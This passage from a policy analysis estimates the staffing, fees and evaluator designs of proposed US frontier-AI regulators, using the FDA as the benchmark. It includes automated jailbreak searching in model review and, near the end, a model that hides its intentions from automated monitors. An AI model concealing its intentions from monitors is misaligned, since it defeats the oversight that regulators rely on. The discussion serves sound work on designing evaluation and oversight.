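The FDA's 80/20 split would make the income steadier. To raise $135 million that way, a regulator could charge each of five developers $21.6 million a year, plus $675,000 for each major model and half that for each update.

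Very large AI developers could easily afford the fees. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the bills before Congress, defines a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If five such developers split $135 million a year equally, each would pay $27 million, or 0.8 percent of the annual average of that minimum development spending. If AI experts cost twice as much as FDA staff, each developer's share would still be under 2 percent.

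The same flat charge of $27 million could be a heavy burden on a smaller company. The bill's next category, "large" developers, starts at three-year totals of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending. For a company at that threshold, the charge would exceed its average annual revenue. A regulator would therefore need to scale its fees to company size or offer waivers, as the FDA does.

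### Whether fees bind the regulator to the industry

Critics of the FDA's fees worry that an agency won't be strict with companies that provide most of its funding. *Certified Safe*, which suggests similar fees for AI, warns that they could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

The FDA's fee structure partly addresses this criticism. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the agency later decides. The money goes into a common pool, so a review team doesn't depend on the fee from the drug it is reviewing. Approved drugs also bring in annual fees, but the FDA sets its rates to reach a revenue target, so approving more drugs mainly spreads the same total over more products.

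The negotiations before each five-year renewal give companies more leverage, because without a renewal the agency would lose about three quarters of the program's funding. Companies can influence how fast the FDA works, even if they can't buy a particular decision. Researchers still disagree about whether the deadlines have led to more safety problems.

Dependence on fees could be a bigger problem in AI than in drug review, because so few companies would pay them. The FDA collected 2,781 annual product fees in fiscal year 2025. If five AI developers paid equal shares and one stopped building frontier models, the regulator would lose a fifth of its fee income or have to charge each of the others a quarter more. Congress could reduce the companies' influence by making the fee permanent, setting review deadlines without negotiating them with the companies, and guaranteeing some public funding.

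Large developers might also use the regulator against smaller rivals. *Certified Safe* notes that this can happen even without lobbying, because companies more experienced with an approval process tend to get through it faster. It suggests spending some of the fee income on subsidies for small and new firms.

### Three bills with different evaluators

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

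| Bill | Who evaluates | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer sponsor the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise strong government oversight but give no budget or number of evaluators.

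METR has six evaluators at Anthropic. Placing the same number of government evaluators in each of five companies would take 30 FTEs and cost about $11 million a year, but it would supply less than a quarter of the 132 FTEs of direct review in the example. Supplying all 132 would take about 26 evaluators per company. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and enforcing those limits would take staff time between releases as well.

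Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. At 60 a year, developers would release about 90 models during those 18 months.

But a shorter delay would leave less time to recruit. If hiring and training took as long as they do at the FDA, many new evaluators would still be learning the job when reviews began, even with 18 months to prepare.

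### How private verifiers would work

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on private evaluation. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that version, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license verification organizations. To get a license, an organization would have to describe its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

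A verifier would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and efforts to fix problems, so the work would depend more on the number of companies than on the number of models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, verifiers would report at least twice a year. Two reports a year on each of five companies would take 38 FTEs if each report took as much work as an average NME or BLA review, compared with 132 FTEs for reviewing every model. But a developer could release several models between reports.

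A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. Officials would then spend more time working out which ones matter.

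Payment could create a conflict of interest. The July text separately requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer may pay its auditor, though neither may hold a financial interest in the other. If a developer can choose its auditor, it can also replace a strict one, whereas a drug company has no alternative to the FDA. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill requires GAO to report annually on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

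The government would still need staff if it used private verifiers, especially under the MONITOR Act, because officials would still have to approve each model. If reading a verifier's report and making a decision took 773 hours, the FDA's average for a supplement about effectiveness, 60 releases would require 22 FTEs in addition to the verifiers' staff.

### The capacity of the government office

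The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as substantial or material. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists these duties and others, including reviewing which developers the law covers and setting up confidential incident reporting.

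At the FDA's hiring speed, a new office would spend at least five of those six months recruiting its first employees. It could borrow staff from CAISI, but CAISI is small. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes this as too little to assess models systematically. At the FDA's full cost per FTE, $15 million would pay for about 42 staff years, a ninth of the 380 in the example.

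An earlier draft bill, known as GAAIA, included more money. Roll Call reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three fiscal years, on top of license fees from verifiers, and let the center pay more for critical technical experts. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would also move CAISI out of the Commerce Department's standards institute. At the FDA's cost per FTE, $100 million would pay for about 282 FTEs, roughly three quarters of the staff needed in the example.

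But the same draft would end CAISI's authority three years after becoming law. An expert who took a year to hire and another year to train would have only one year left to work at full speed. The end date would also make it harder to recruit people from permanent jobs in industry.

Understaffing can weaken a review requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them anyway if it misses a deadline. The institute points out that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The FDA worked under a similar rule until 1962.

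A law could instead keep a model off the market until the review was finished. A staff shortage would then delay developers' releases, giving them a reason to support more funding for the regulator and also to press it to finish quickly.

### The case for government staff and the case for private ones

The Washington Examiner article argues for licensing verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, "because the tests don't exist yet". Several competing organizations might well develop better methods than one government office. They could also pay more than the civil service allows and hire without following federal rules.

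Competition would also duplicate work. At the FDA's rates, a cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy would cost about $740,000 if five people worked on it for five months. Three verifiers that each built their own would spend $2.2 million. That is a small part of a $135 million budget, but each project would occupy security experts who could have been reviewing models.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It could certainly be simpler if the government managed to hire the staff, since one team could compare the confidential results of every developer, as the FDA does with drug companies.

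Figures in *Certified Safe* suggest that a government agency would struggle to recruit AI experts. About 15 percent of Americans work in government, compared with around 9 percent of people with doctorates and 5 percent of those with doctorates in AI. In a 2020 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, AI PhDs rated government jobs below academia and industry for growth opportunities, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their research interests. Higher salaries would not fix these problems. Background checks and security clearances may put off other candidates.

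The report nevertheless suggests that a regulator might manage the shortage by bringing in academics as consultants on particular projects and by learning from each confidential review. Academics would help most with narrow questions, such as whether a virology test is realistic. But a consultant who saw one model a year would learn much less than a permanent reviewer about how developers present their evidence.

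The paper's three urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation techniques, start defining when a model is ready for release, and track computing power better. None is about hiring. The paper also calls for research into reducing the regulatory burden and for strong information and personnel security at the regulator before approvals begin. Developing tests and standards before hiring makes sense, because reviewers would otherwise spend much of their time inventing them. But a government that waited for good tests before recruiting would be at least a year or two late if it hired and trained people as slowly as the FDA does.

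Private verifiers would recruit from the same small group of specialists. If CAISI's best staff left for better-paid jobs with these verifiers, the total number of experts would stay the same and the government would be less able to check the verifiers' work.

### The FDA's assistant Elsa

Software could reduce the number of experts needed. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model. The agency said Elsa's uses included summarizing side effects, comparing drug labels and writing code for databases. After an earlier pilot of generative AI, the FDA quoted a CDER official as saying that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes.

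Three days is 24 working hours, or 0.3 percent of an average NME or BLA review. A review would need to contain a hundred such tasks for the tool to save 2,400 hours, or 31 percent. The claim may be true of some tasks, but it is weak evidence of the time saved across a whole review, which also includes arguing over ambiguous evidence, meeting the company and waiting for its answers.

The FDA's recorded hours don't yet show that Elsa has reduced review time. The average for an NME or BLA rose slightly in the latest three-year period, which ended in September 2025. But Elsa was available for only the last four months of that period, so even a large effect would barely have changed the average. Figures for fiscal year 2026 will be a better test, though CDER also had far fewer staff that year, and a fall in hours could mean reviewers were rushing.

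Some FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Reviewers who use its summaries therefore have to check them against the originals. Checking a single citation is quick, but finding out whether a summary of a 200-page document omits something important takes much longer, because the reviewer may have to read the document.

A simple calculation shows when a tool saves time. Suppose a task takes an expert *t* hours, checking the tool's answer takes *c* hours, and the expert has to redo a share *p* of the answers from the beginning. The tool saves time only if:

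c + pt < t

If an expert takes eight hours to do a task alone and has to redo a quarter of a tool's answers, the average time per task falls to four hours when checking each answer takes two hours. If checking takes seven hours, the average rises to nine, and the expert would have been faster without the tool.

### AI systems as safety researchers and judges

AI systems can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study at Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

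All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Parts of model assessment are similar. An agent could write many variations of a known test, or search for jailbreaks when another program can confirm whether each one works. The study is weaker evidence that agents could find a danger nobody has described yet, or that the same methods would work on a frontier model.

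Judging safety research seems to be much harder for AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs. The estimate for humans was 77 percent, so experts often disagree too.

Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best model's result is at the edge of what luck could produce and well below the human estimate.

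In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and they did no better than the earlier ones. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The results suggest that progress in coding and cyberattacks has not brought similar progress in this kind of judgment, though with so few pairs, a score slightly below 50 percent doesn't show that a model's judgment is worse than chance.

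Choosing between research proposals and deciding whether a model is safe to release both involve weighing an argument without a score to confirm the answer, though the two tasks are not the same. Until models do better on such tasks, a regulator would have little reason to let a model make the final judgment.

### Where automation saves hours and where it adds checking

The table applies these results to the main tasks in a model review. The last column is an estimate because no evaluator has published hours with and without automation.

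| Task | What experts still have to do | Likely effect on expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an established test on a new version | Check the setup and look for cheating | Large saving |
| Searching for jailbreaks that a program can verify | Decide how serious each one is | Large saving |
| Sorting through records of test runs | Read flagged records and a sample of the rest | Large saving when there are many records |
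| Summarizing a developer's documents | Check facts and look for omissions | Small saving or none |
| Judging whether a safety argument holds | Work through the argument themselves | Extra checking |
| Looking for dangers nobody has listed | Investigate every suggestion | More work, but perhaps better coverage |

The amount of material matters when experts review records of test runs. Suppose an expert needs a day to read each record and a program flags a tenth of them as suspicious. For 1,000 runs, the expert could read the 100 flagged records and 100 others chosen at random, which would take 200 days instead of 1,000. If the random sample contained no problems, the program probably missed problems in fewer than 3 percent of the unflagged records.

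The same method works poorly for a small test. AISI's Zero Energy results came from 23 runs. An expert who read three flagged records and five of the other twenty would save 15 days, but finding nothing in those five would be weak evidence about the remaining 15. Reading every record is safer when a single missed one could change the decision.

A program can also miss the same problem every time, for instance if the model under review has learned to hide its intentions from automated monitors. Having people read random samples helps only if they can recognize what the program missed. If the regulator's program runs on one developer's model, that company would in effect help judge its own products and its rivals'. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, but experts would then have to investigate cases where the models disagree.
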